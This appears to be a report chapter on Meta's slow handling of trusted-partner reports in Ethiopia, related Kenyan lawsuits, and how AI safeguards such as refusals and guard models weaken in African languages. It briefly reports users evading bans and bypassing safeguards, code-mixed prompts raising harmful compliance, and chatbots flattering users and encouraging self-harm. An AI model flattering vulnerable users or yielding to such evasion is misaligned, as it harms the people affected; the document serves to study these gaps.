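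Volume alone does not seem to explain the delays. The channel received about 1,000 reports a month, and Meta said more than 50 people in two teams worked on the programme. If 50 people worked on it full time, each would handle about one report per working day. Either most of them spent little of their time on it, or reports were delayed as they moved between teams. Meta didn't give Internews the staffing figures needed to tell which.

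Meta objected that such a small sample did not represent "a full or accurate picture of the program". It blamed the pandemic for poor service between 2019 and 2021, said it generally expected to deal with reports in one to five days, and pointed out that unclear reports take longer. The sample is indeed a poor basis for estimating an average. Internews recruited partners it already knew, and frustrated partners may have been more eager to talk. But Meta had declined to tell its other partners about the review, and also declined to disclose its average response time, which would have been the simplest way to rebut the findings.

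Both accounts could be largely true. One partner that filed many reports said that most now received an answer within five days, but about a fifth waited weeks for one or never got one. An acceptable average can hide such delays, which matter most in urgent cases. Abrham Meareg's father died about three weeks after the first post about him, which would have left time to act on an answer that came within five days but not on one that took two months.

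Meta's later account of Ethiopia is more positive. According to its *Human Rights Report*, the company met its Ethiopian partners every month in 2023, and they assessed the danger of misinformation and veiled threats. Worldwide, partners' reports helped Meta remove 49,600 items that year. In Haiti, Meta's investigators searched for related posts after partners alerted the company to a new vigilante movement, so a single good report can also improve detection. But the account doesn't include response times, which were the partners' main complaint, so it is unclear how quickly Meta removed the 49,600 items.

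Local groups can also help correct wrongful removals. In December 2025, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, ruled that the company had wrongly removed a comment on Kenyan politics because it mistook one word for a slur. *The Most Important Thing* (Oversight Board, 2026) recounts that a Kenyan coalition had submitted a comment on the case. The Board issued just over 50 decisions in 2023, so it is better suited to correcting a general mistake about a word than to handling an emergency.

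### The same channel in two wars

Ukrainian partners told Internews that since the Russian invasion of February 2022 they had usually received answers from Meta within 24 to 72 hours. Ethiopian partners waited weeks or months, although they were reporting similar threats, incitement, disinformation and compromised accounts through the same channel. Local organisations had already found the Ethiopian posts, understood them and passed them on, so the delay occurred inside Meta. Internews therefore argues that the company could provide the Ukrainian level of service anywhere if it chose to pay for it.

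Several other differences between the two countries weaken that comparison:

- **Language.** Ukrainian and Russian have far more digital text than Amharic or Tigrinya, and Meta probably had more staff who could read them.
- **Politics.** The invader of Ukraine was a foreign state under Western sanctions. In Ethiopia the government was itself a party to the war, so removing posts by its supporters risked a dispute with the authorities.
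- **Verification.** Ethiopia's weak press made claims harder for Meta to check.
- **Timing.** Much of the war in Tigray fell within the pandemic years, for which Meta admits poor service. The fast answers in Ukraine began later.
- **Sample size.** Meta has at most a handful of partners in each country, so the contrast may rest on the experience of very few organisations.

The first three could explain why Meta took longer to decide, but not why it did not reply, because it can acknowledge a report or ask for more evidence before it knows whether a claim is true.

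Comparing Ukraine before and after the invasion avoids several of these problems. Partners there said that Meta had answered more slowly before the invasion. The languages were the same, and the war is unlikely to have made it easier for Ukrainian organisations to document and report posts. The most plausible explanation is that Meta assigned more staff to Ukraine or gave it higher priority. Recovery from the pandemic may explain part of the change, but partners elsewhere still had long delays in 2022 and 2023.

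Meta also had reason to expect trouble in Ethiopia. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to create rapid channels for civil society there to report content (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). One Ethiopian partner said that Facebook staff answered its reports by saying they were not "arbiters of truth". The misinformation and harm rule did not require them to be, because it relies on outside experts to judge the claim.

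All this suggests that Meta's allocation of staff was the main cause of the slow replies. Ethiopia's weakness may still have contributed indirectly. Governments whose opinion mattered to Meta sympathized with Ukraine, while Ethiopian users had little means of pressuring the company.

### Who pays for the reporting

Meta does not pay its partners for reporting. Since 2021 it has donated to roughly half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and it describes these donations as support for civil society rather than payment for a service. None of the partners that Internews interviewed had received one.

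The work is also hard on the people who do it. Staff read threats and watch violent videos, often about their own communities. The in-app reporting tool requires them to use their personal accounts, which many refuse to do or do only reluctantly. In some countries partners report posts by armed groups or by people close to the government, and could face reprisals if their role became known. Some worry that Meta employees who deal with their government might see who sent a report. Most countries with a partner have only one or two, so activists and journalists in trouble turn to the same few people for help.

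Much of the money comes from foreign aid. The partners who reported most regularly had projects devoted to monitoring harmful content, funded by bodies such as the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the US State Department, the UN Development Programme and the European Commission. Internews estimates that millions of dollars in public aid support work that benefits Meta.

That made the channel vulnerable to US government decisions. The government froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID that July. This may have reduced reporting out of proportion to the number of partners affected, because a small share of partners sent a large share of the reports and the most active ones tended to have monitoring grants. The loss is hard to measure from outside because Meta keeps its list of partners private for their safety and refused to give Internews even a regional breakdown.

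Meta's own retreat from fact-checking may have a similar effect. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would drop its fact-checkers in the United States. The announcement did not end fact-checking elsewhere, but the misinformation and harm rule requires somebody with authority to establish that a claim is false. Where the press is weak, a fact-checking organisation may be the only body able to do that. If that organisation loses its funding, a partner can still warn Meta about a dangerous rumour but may struggle to show that the rumour is false.

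These losses come as Ethiopia's need for fast reporting is probably growing again. The truce that ended the fighting in Tigray in November 2022 has collapsed, according to Gathimba.

### The Ethiopian claim in Kenya

Abrham Meareg brought his case in Kenya, where he lives and where the contractor Sama moderated Facebook posts from much of Africa. His fellow claimants are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group. Facebook posts had falsely called Tekle an agent of the party that governed Tigray, and he says he can't safely return to Ethiopia. The claimants want a $2.4 billion fund for victims of violence they say Facebook helped incite, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

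The claimants rely on Kenya's constitution, which protects life, dignity and equality and excludes incitement from freedom of expression. They argue that Meta violated these rights by failing to remove dangerous posts and by using algorithms that recommended them to more people. To connect the case to Kenya, they cite the Nairobi moderation centre, Meta's advertising business there and the posts Facebook showed to Kenyan users.

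Meta replied that it was not registered in Kenya and had no employees there, that the harm had occurred abroad, and that its terms of service send disputes to US courts. On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected Meta's application to strike out the case. Capital FM (2025) reported the ruling as giving Kenyan courts jurisdiction over violations by moderators based in the country. The judge left how closely Meta's decisions about Ethiopia were tied to Kenya as a disputed question of fact for the trial, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025).

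The judge also asked for a bench of at least three judges because the case raised unsettled questions of public importance, including whether a company is liable when its AI systems amplify harmful content and whether those systems discriminate by treating some regions worse than others. If the judges find that the systems do discriminate, a company's commercial decision to protect users in one country better than those in another could become a legal matter.

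The trial has not begun. On 12 November 2026, the court was due to hear Meta's objections to the claimants' request to add new evidence. That date is almost four years after the claim was filed and five years after the killing.

### The moderators' claims

Former moderators have brought separate cases about how Meta and its contractor, Sama, treated them. Daniel Motaung, whom Sama recruited from South Africa in 2019, says that job advertisements hid the nature of the work, that the work left him with post-traumatic stress disorder, and that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. Sama denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* follows the case.

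About 185 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs with Sama. They say Sama dismissed them for organising a union and that Majorel, the firm that took over the work, refused to hire them. They want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

Meta's main defence is that it never employed any of these people. Motaung's lawyers answer that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because its staff worked in Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time. In June 2023 Kenya's employment court accepted a similar argument in the larger case, finding that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, partly because they used its technology, as DW's *Kenya* reported. If a platform is legally responsible for its contractor's staff, it has more reason to care whether they have enough training, time and psychological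 support to judge posts properly, which matters for users as well as workers.

| Case | Filed | Rulings on jurisdiction | Latest step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute | December 2022 | High Court allowed the case, April 2025 | Hearing on new evidence scheduled for 12 November 2026 | Gathimba |
| Motaung | May 2022 | Employment court allowed the case, February 2023; Meta lost its appeal, September 2024 | Judge postponed a ruling, February 2026 | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
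| About 185 moderators | 2023 | Employment court allowed the case, April 2023; Meta lost its appeal, September 2024 | Judge postponed a ruling, February 2026 | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, ABC News |

Meta has lost every main ruling on jurisdiction, but the claimants have gained little. In June 2023 the employment court ordered Meta and Sama to keep the moderators' jobs open, pay them until the full hearing and provide proper psychological care, according to Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the moderators. The companies did not pay, but in December 2023 another judge, Mathews Nduma Nderi, found that Meta was not in contempt because it had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order (The Star, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*, 2023).

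Nderi was due to rule in both moderators' cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2026) reported that the claimants considered asking the chief justice to intervene. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reported that in November the Oversight Lab, a human rights group that monitors Africa's technology sector, was still calling for compensation and for stricter regulation of outsourcing firms. Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

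Meta and the court both contributed to the delay. Meta contested jurisdiction in all three cases and appealed when it lost the two brought by moderators, which took more than a year. The postponement in February 2026 came from the court. Gathimba also argues that the Kenyan government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. If so, the government has an economic reason to avoid a confrontation, even though Kenyan judges are willing to hear a claim against a large foreign company.

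The Ethiopian case could also discourage companies from hiring local moderators. According to Gathimba, the High Court based its jurisdiction on the fact that Facebook posts were still being reviewed in Nairobi when the claimants filed. Sama stopped that work three months later, in March 2023. A company that reads the ruling narrowly might conclude that hiring moderators in a country exposes it to lawsuits there, and that hiring them elsewhere would be safer. A court could reduce that incentive by also accepting advertising, or harm to local users, as a sufficient connection to the country.

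### A faster result in Brazil

A regulator in Brazil got results much sooner. In July 2024 the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its generative AI, and threatened to fine it 50,000 reais (then about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and give them a simpler way to object.

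The fine was tiny for a company of Meta's size, so it probably mattered less to Meta than access to one of its largest markets. The order also took effect at once, while the Kenyan claimants have to win a trial first. Compliance was fairly easy to define, because Meta only had to send the notices and provide the form. By contrast, if a Kenyan court ordered Meta to moderate Amharic properly, it would first have to decide how many mistakes were acceptable, and then obtain the data to count them.

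## Which AI safeguards need local institutions?

Facebook's safeguards in Myanmar and Ethiopia depended on reviewers, partner organisations and courts. A chatbot maker relies on a longer list of safeguards. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained refusals, automatic detection, human review of flagged conversations, account bans, referrals to crisis services, and reports to the police if a user seems about to hurt someone. Other safeguards work outside the chat, such as labels on AI-made images and public records of incidents. The table sorts fourteen safeguards by what each needs from outside the provider's software.

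| Safeguard | Institution it presumes | What remains if that is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | None at the moment of use | The refusal, which may be weaker in a low-resource language |
| Guard model (a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe) | None at the moment of use | The filter, with more errors in languages it barely learned |
| Human review of flagged chats | Reviewers who know the language and the place | An automatic flag that nobody can interpret |
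| Account ban | A reliable way to recognise the same person again | A delay until the user opens another account |
| Identity check | Official documents that most people hold, and legal limits on who sees the data | A name and age that users enter themselves |
| Crisis referral | A helpline that answers | The chatbot's own reply, and friends or relatives |
| Police referral | Police who read the report and act lawfully | A refusal and a ban |
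| Child-abuse report | A clearing house, and police who investigate its reports | A blocked image and a stored record |
| Removal of intimate images | A court, regulator or hotline that platforms listen to | Whatever a platform removes under its own rules |
| Content label | Platforms that preserve it and viewers who know what it means | Hidden data that a specialist may be able to read |
| Election information | An election authority that publishes accurate details | A refusal, or an answer from less reliable sources |
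| Warning to cyber defenders | A response team with the staff to fix the flaw | The provider's block on the attacker's account |
| Incident reporting | Journalists, regulators and researchers who record events | The provider's private logs |
| Published risk report | Courts, regulators and a press that act on it | Changes the company makes for its own reasons |

Trained refusals and guard models are the only safeguards that work without anyone else's help when the model is used. A company can hire its own reviewers, but labels depend mostly on other companies, and several of the remaining safeguards depend on public bodies. The provider's controls don't bind someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer.

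### Reviewers, bans and identity checks

At OpenAI, automated systems search conversations for signs of danger. Because software can miss intent or nuance, trained staff then review what the systems flag and decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the user or investigate further. OpenAI does not say how many reviewers it has or which languages they read. If a flagged chat is in Amharic and no reviewer reads it, the team has to rely on machine translation, which can be as badly wrong as Facebook's was in Burmese. A large provider could fix this by hiring reviewers who know the language, as Facebook eventually did for Myanmar.

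An AI provider can ban a user only by closing their account, which doesn't stop the person from opening another. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The company deactivated the account, but the user opened another and kept talking to ChatGPT. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI discovered the second account only after police announced the killer's name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

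OpenAI already had systems to stop banned users from returning, and Canada has identity documents and capable police. The ban failed because the company could not tell that two accounts belonged to the same person. Nobody knows whether a better ban would have prevented the attack, since the shooter could have used another chatbot.

Local conditions can make it harder for a provider to recognise a returning user. The provider can try to use a phone number, payment card, device or internet address, but these are less useful where people share phones, use only the free version, or can buy a SIM card without registering it. Strict enforcement then also blocks the wrong people, because a ban on one shared device may lock out a whole family.

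An identity check would make bans harder to evade, but it needs official documents that most adults hold and that are difficult to forge. Where many people have no papers, the check excludes them along with the offenders. It also links legal names to private conversations, so to be safe it needs courts that would stop officials from demanding the chats, which a country with a strong identity system may still lack.

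### Labels on AI-made content

A label can be a visible notice, a record attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the image or sound. It helps only if the AI tool adds it, every platform that carries the file preserves and displays it, and the viewer knows what it means. A screenshot loses the attached record but may keep a watermark. Someone who reads only Amharic is unlikely to understand a notice in English.

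A country's institutions matter least in the early stages of labelling AI-generated content. AI companies decide whether to add labels, and platforms decide whether to show them and in which languages. A platform that knows a video is artificial but displays the notice only in major languages has made a choice about cost. Whether viewers understand the labels depends more on local schools, journalists and public campaigns.

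Labels also can't show whether an unlabelled video is real. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, warns in its preliminary report that people find it harder and harder to tell authentic content from AI-made content, even as labelling tools improve. It also describes the "liar's dividend": because convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. Settling such a dispute takes a newspaper, laboratory or court that the public trusts. In Ethiopia, where the independent press was too weak to verify reports of massacres, a soldier filmed committing a crime could claim the video was AI-made, and the lack of a label would not show whether the claim was true.

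### Why quiet countries may only look safe

Public databases of AI incidents are meant to help developers and governments learn from failures, but someone has to record those failures first. As of May 2026, only the European Union and California required companies to report AI incidents, and New York was due to follow in 2027, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). None of these laws requires companies to publish the reports, so the main public databases draw mostly on news coverage.

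Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, a database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition. In their example of a harm that never reaches a database, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the problem.

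Small differences at each filter compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters in a country with an active press and a 50% chance in a country with few reporters. Databases would record about 26% of harms in the first country and 1.6% in the second. If both countries had the same number of harms, the one with few reporters would look about 17 times safer.

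Africa's share of recorded AI incidents fits this pattern. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 4.2% of those in the independent AI Incident Database. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Lower use of AI explains part of the gap, but if Africans used AI at only half the average rate for the Global South, they would still make up roughly 7% of the world's users.

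The AI Incident Database searches African news and fact-checking services, which may explain its higher share. But it is much smaller than the OECD's monitor, so that share probably represents fewer cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the database's media reports were almost exclusively in English. In another database, AIAAIC, three countries account for 60% of incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Research that uses these collections has the same gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, used all three and cautions that its figures are not global.

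Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, which leave visible evidence for reporters. Other misuse takes more investigation to uncover. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that the jihadist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons, and had bypassed their safeguards. Without investigators who know the region, a provider may never learn which of its safeguards failed.

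Even in the United States, records of AI harm depend on who chooses to report it. Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The database held only six individual cases for 2025, so most of the increase seems to come from a few broad reports, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

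Changes to the databases could widen the gap between countries. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD acknowledges that news reports capture only a subset of incidents, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions "wherever they exist". That will mainly improve the record for countries with busy courts. Mandatory reporting would help more, but it needs an authority to enforce it. India has no general AI law, and *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends adding AI incident reporting to the country's telecoms rules, partly because voluntary participation leads to under-reporting in critical infrastructure.

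Until the records improve, an empty entry should count as unknown rather than safe. Mengesha and colleagues apply this rule by having analysts estimate how many people use a system separately from how much harm it does, and decline to answer if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

### When does disclosure protect people?

Published risk reports also depend on local institutions, because someone has to act on what they reveal. Liz Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that international safety frameworks assume working courts, strong data protection authorities and a robust press. Transparency reports and voluntary commitments can be reasonable tools where those exist, because "the surrounding institutions convert disclosure into consequences", but they fail or create new harms where those are missing.

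Orembo works for the research organisation Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Her article is an argument rather than a study, and her examples concern harm from ordinary use more than deliberate misuse. They include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, automated welfare decisions that people cannot appeal, and a digital identity programme that citizens cannot refuse. Her reasoning also applies to misuse, because disclosing that a chatbot can help scammers does not help their victims unless somebody makes the company respond.

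US securities law allows a partial test because it requires listed companies to disclose risks that would matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents since 2016 with the filings of the companies involved. For 1,901 incidents, filings were available from both before and after. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident.

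Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, they missed a 2024 change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when someone can make it expensive for them, for example through a lawsuit or a fine. This is an interpretation, because they observed the disclosures but not the costs. It agrees with Orembo's interpretation and suggests that harm in a country with weak courts will appear in fewer filings, though the study did not compare countries.

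Disclosure has improved. Filings omitted 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. But since 2024 they have omitted 96% of the harms to society at large. The study also leaves out companies not listed in the United States. These included OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

When companies did fix something, it was usually because of outside pressure. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute all three changes to regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure.

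They also cite two cases in which publicity seems to have been enough, without any new fine. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit exposed them. But US mines already had government inspectors, and both groups of companies had investors or customers who could read the results, so these cases do not show that disclosure works where nobody can react to it.

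A stronger objection to Orembo is that the consequence can come from abroad. Meta switched off face recognition for Facebook users everywhere, so a settlement in Illinois also protected people in Addis Ababa. A foreign court or newspaper can protect people in a country with weak institutions when both the product and the fix are the same worldwide. This does not work for a failure that only Tigrinya speakers encounter, because no court in Illinois will learn of it. It also fails when a company limits the remedy to one country, as Meta did with the notices it gave Brazilians about AI training.

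Voluntary commitments are harder to test. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, for example, aim to expand the evidence on how people use advanced AI, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*. A company that abandons such a promise risks little more than embarrassment, as Meta's withdrawal from the Internews review showed. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness, so evidence that voluntary commitments work is scarce in rich countries too.

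Orembo's argument applies only partly to national evaluation institutes. These institutes test AI models but cannot fine anyone, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. Orembo notes that companies give them access to models voluntarily. If a company ignores a finding, a regulator has to take over. But an institute can report a fault privately before release, and the company may fix it to avoid trouble later. This does not require a local court, though somebody has to test the model in the language concerned, and few countries in the Global South belong to the international network of institutes.

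Kenya shows how much has to be in place besides a regulator. Its communications regulator has set up a scheme for supervising new AI applications, and an AI bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026, according to *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (Orembo, 2026). If parliament passes the bill, breaking its disclosure rules could bring a fine of up to a million shillings (less than $10,000) or six months in prison, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026*. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Kenya also has less leverage over companies than Brazil, which could use its large market to put pressure on Meta, although the threat of prison may deter executives whom Kenya can prosecute.

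Orembo is therefore right that disclosure needs an enforcer, but the enforcer does not have to be local. Her argument is strongest for harms that occur in only one country or language.

### What the UN panel found in low-resource settings

Orembo also cites the UN panel as finding that AI systems are least predictable in low-resource environments. The panel more specifically reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English, that missing data makes systems perform worse in local contexts, and that safeguards may not fit the way people use technology. For example, a scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, while a filter may have been trained on English messages about bank accounts.

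The panel's clearest example comes from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and antibiotics into insecticides in text telling patients what they had received intravenously. The panel concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned. These are translation errors rather than misuse, but a reviewer who relied on the same software to judge a threat would risk being misled by similar errors.

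The panel also says that the Global South is more vulnerable to AI misuse because it has limited local resilience and capacity to reduce harm. This claim is the closest to Orembo's argument and may well be true, but the panel supports it poorly. In one passage, the only reference is a dataset of stereotypes in different languages, which does not measure how well police, banks or courts respond to misuse.

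Medicine provides better evidence that institutions matter. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and saved thousands from preventable blindness. An existing care network gave patients follow-up treatment. Without the clinics, the software would have detected the disease, but patients would have gone untreated. Similarly, a classifier can flag a threat that no officer investigates. In general, the panel found measurable benefits from medical AI where referral routes, clinics and reliable translation were already in place.

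The report does not describe all poorer countries as incapable. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI assistant that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found that similar support in English improved outcomes. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models themselves, and government experts mainly receive whatever test results the developers choose to share.

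The panel acknowledges that most evidence on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that there is little evidence on whether governance measures work. It can therefore say with some confidence that models perform worse in Tigrinya, but it can say much less about how often an Ethiopian institution fails to act on a warning.

### How chatbots differ from social platforms

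Facebook mostly moderated content after users had published it. A chatbot can refuse before the harmful text exists, and the refusal doesn't require a police officer, court or helpline. If the man in Ethiopia asks a chatbot to write his threat, the provider has a chance to stop him that Facebook never had. He can still write the threat himself, so refusal matters most when he needs the model's help, for instance to produce hundreds of convincing messages or to build a weapon.

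The provider also sees the whole exchange. OpenAI looks for patterns across long conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone may look different after twenty others. A Facebook reviewer who read "kiss him" needed local knowledge to recognise a call to kill. In a chat, the user may already have explained what he means and whom he has in mind, so a reviewer may need less local knowledge. But users can mislead a chatbot about their purpose, for example by claiming to be writing a novel, and a long conversation then adds more false context.

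A chatbot provider does not know whether the man sent the threat, to whom, or what happened next, and it cannot recall text that someone has copied into a private message. Facebook could see the post, its audience and the replies, and it could delete the post. The difference is smaller for companies such as Meta that run both a chatbot and a social platform, although they would still have to connect the two.

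Moderation relied heavily on reports from users and trusted partners, which are lost when outsiders cannot see the conversation. The target of a threat cannot report a chat she has never seen, and she probably cannot tell that a chatbot wrote the message, let alone which one. Local organisations can still tell a provider about slang, scams and armed groups, as in the investigation of Boko Haram. But the provider has to find the dangerous conversation itself, using detection systems that are probably weakest in the languages where it has the fewest reviewers.

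Some criticism of ranking algorithms does not apply to ordinary chatbots, which have no feed that spreads one user's anger to thousands of others. But chatbots are subject to similar commercial pressure. The UN panel describes how they learn to flatter and agree with users, which prolongs conversations and can reinforce paranoid or suicidal thinking. As with Facebook's ranking, more reviewers would not fix the problem if the model itself tells frightened or vengeful users what they want to hear.

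The lessons about staffing apply almost unchanged to chatbots. A provider can offer a chatbot in Tigrinya long before it has anyone who can read a flagged conversation in that language, much as Facebook did with its service in Myanmar. Unlike hiring another moderator, improving the model can help every market at once, but only to the extent that the improvement works in each language. Outsiders need figures by country or language to check whether it does, and OpenAI's account of its safeguards includes none.

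## Do refusals and filters hold in low-resource languages?

Trained refusals and guard models work without outside help when someone uses a chatbot, but they have to recognise harmful requests, and they learned mostly from English examples. How well they protect the woman in Ethiopia depends on how much of that training carries over to Amharic, Oromo or Tigrinya, and on whether anyone who speaks the language has checked how well they work in it.

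### Why English safety training carries over only partly

Developers teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Some of this learning carries over from one language to another. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, and one of them, by Wang and colleagues, found that refusals share a similar internal pattern across languages covered by safety training. When refusals fail, the problem usually lies in an earlier step, where the model has to recognise that a request is harmful. Most of the studies attribute this to how little text in the language was in the model's initial training data.

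Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, calculated that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text for training AI. Russian alone makes up 13%. Across 14 African languages, GPT-4o tended to be better at sorting sentences by topic in those with more text. The rank correlation was 0.85, though 14 languages are too few for a precise estimate.

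Models also get less out of the text they do see, because tokenization, which breaks up Quechua words, can also fragment text in unfamiliar scripts. Azime and colleagues suspect that this is why Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones but was much weaker at translating into Amharic. A model that recognizes the topic of a message may still miss the writer's intent, which refusals depend on.

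Harmful requests are even harder for models to recognise when the text mixes languages. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise their earlier experiments, in which models complied with harmful requests several times as often when the text mixed languages as when it was in English. The models gave less weight to the words that signalled danger. The same weakness appeared in messages written by ordinary users, so it can occur without any attempt to deceive the model.

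Recognizing some harms requires local knowledge. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Isa Inuwa-Dutse in which an OpenAI open-weight model, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. Even with a perfect translation, a reviewer in California might not know what the products were. In a test covering 11 cultures, Banerjee and colleagues found that local annotators judged answers harmful or insensitive even though the models looked safe on standard measures of toxic language.

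Fixes made in English may not carry over to other languages either. When Banerjee and colleagues corrected facts in a model in English, the corrections often failed to appear in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. The study tested facts rather than refusals, but a company that patches a safety fault in English has the same reason to test the patch in other languages. Training a model on a new language can also weaken its earlier safety training. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan found this effect even when all the new text was harmless. A local developer who adapts an open-weight model to Tigrinya could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

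### How well filters recognise harm

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in ten African languages. It used questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for that setting. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which a chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and each tested model had to spot the violations.

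The team reported F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100, but a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67, because about half of them contain a violation.

| Model | Type | All in English | Rules in English, conversation in an African language | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
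| DeepSeek-3.1 | General | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Guard | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DynaGuard | Guard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| CultureGuard | Guard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | Guard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | Guard | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard | Guard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when the test was entirely in an African language than when it was in English. The lowest scores are slightly unfair to Llama Guard and NeMoGuard, which apply fixed categories of harm and cannot adopt the rules that the test gave them. But they had the same limitation in English, so it does not explain why NeMoGuard caught almost nothing once the test was in an African language. The drop was not reliably smaller for larger models. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard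 lost 43 points and the smaller one lost 19.

Errors also varied by language. When everything was translated, the models that Abdullahi and colleagues examined most closely misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations, 32% of the Zulu ones and 44% of those in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. The true differences may be larger, because the team kept only conversations that had translated well, which left the least evidence about the languages that software handles worst. It dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because almost all its translations were unusable, and discarded 290 of the 388 Igbo test items for the same reason.

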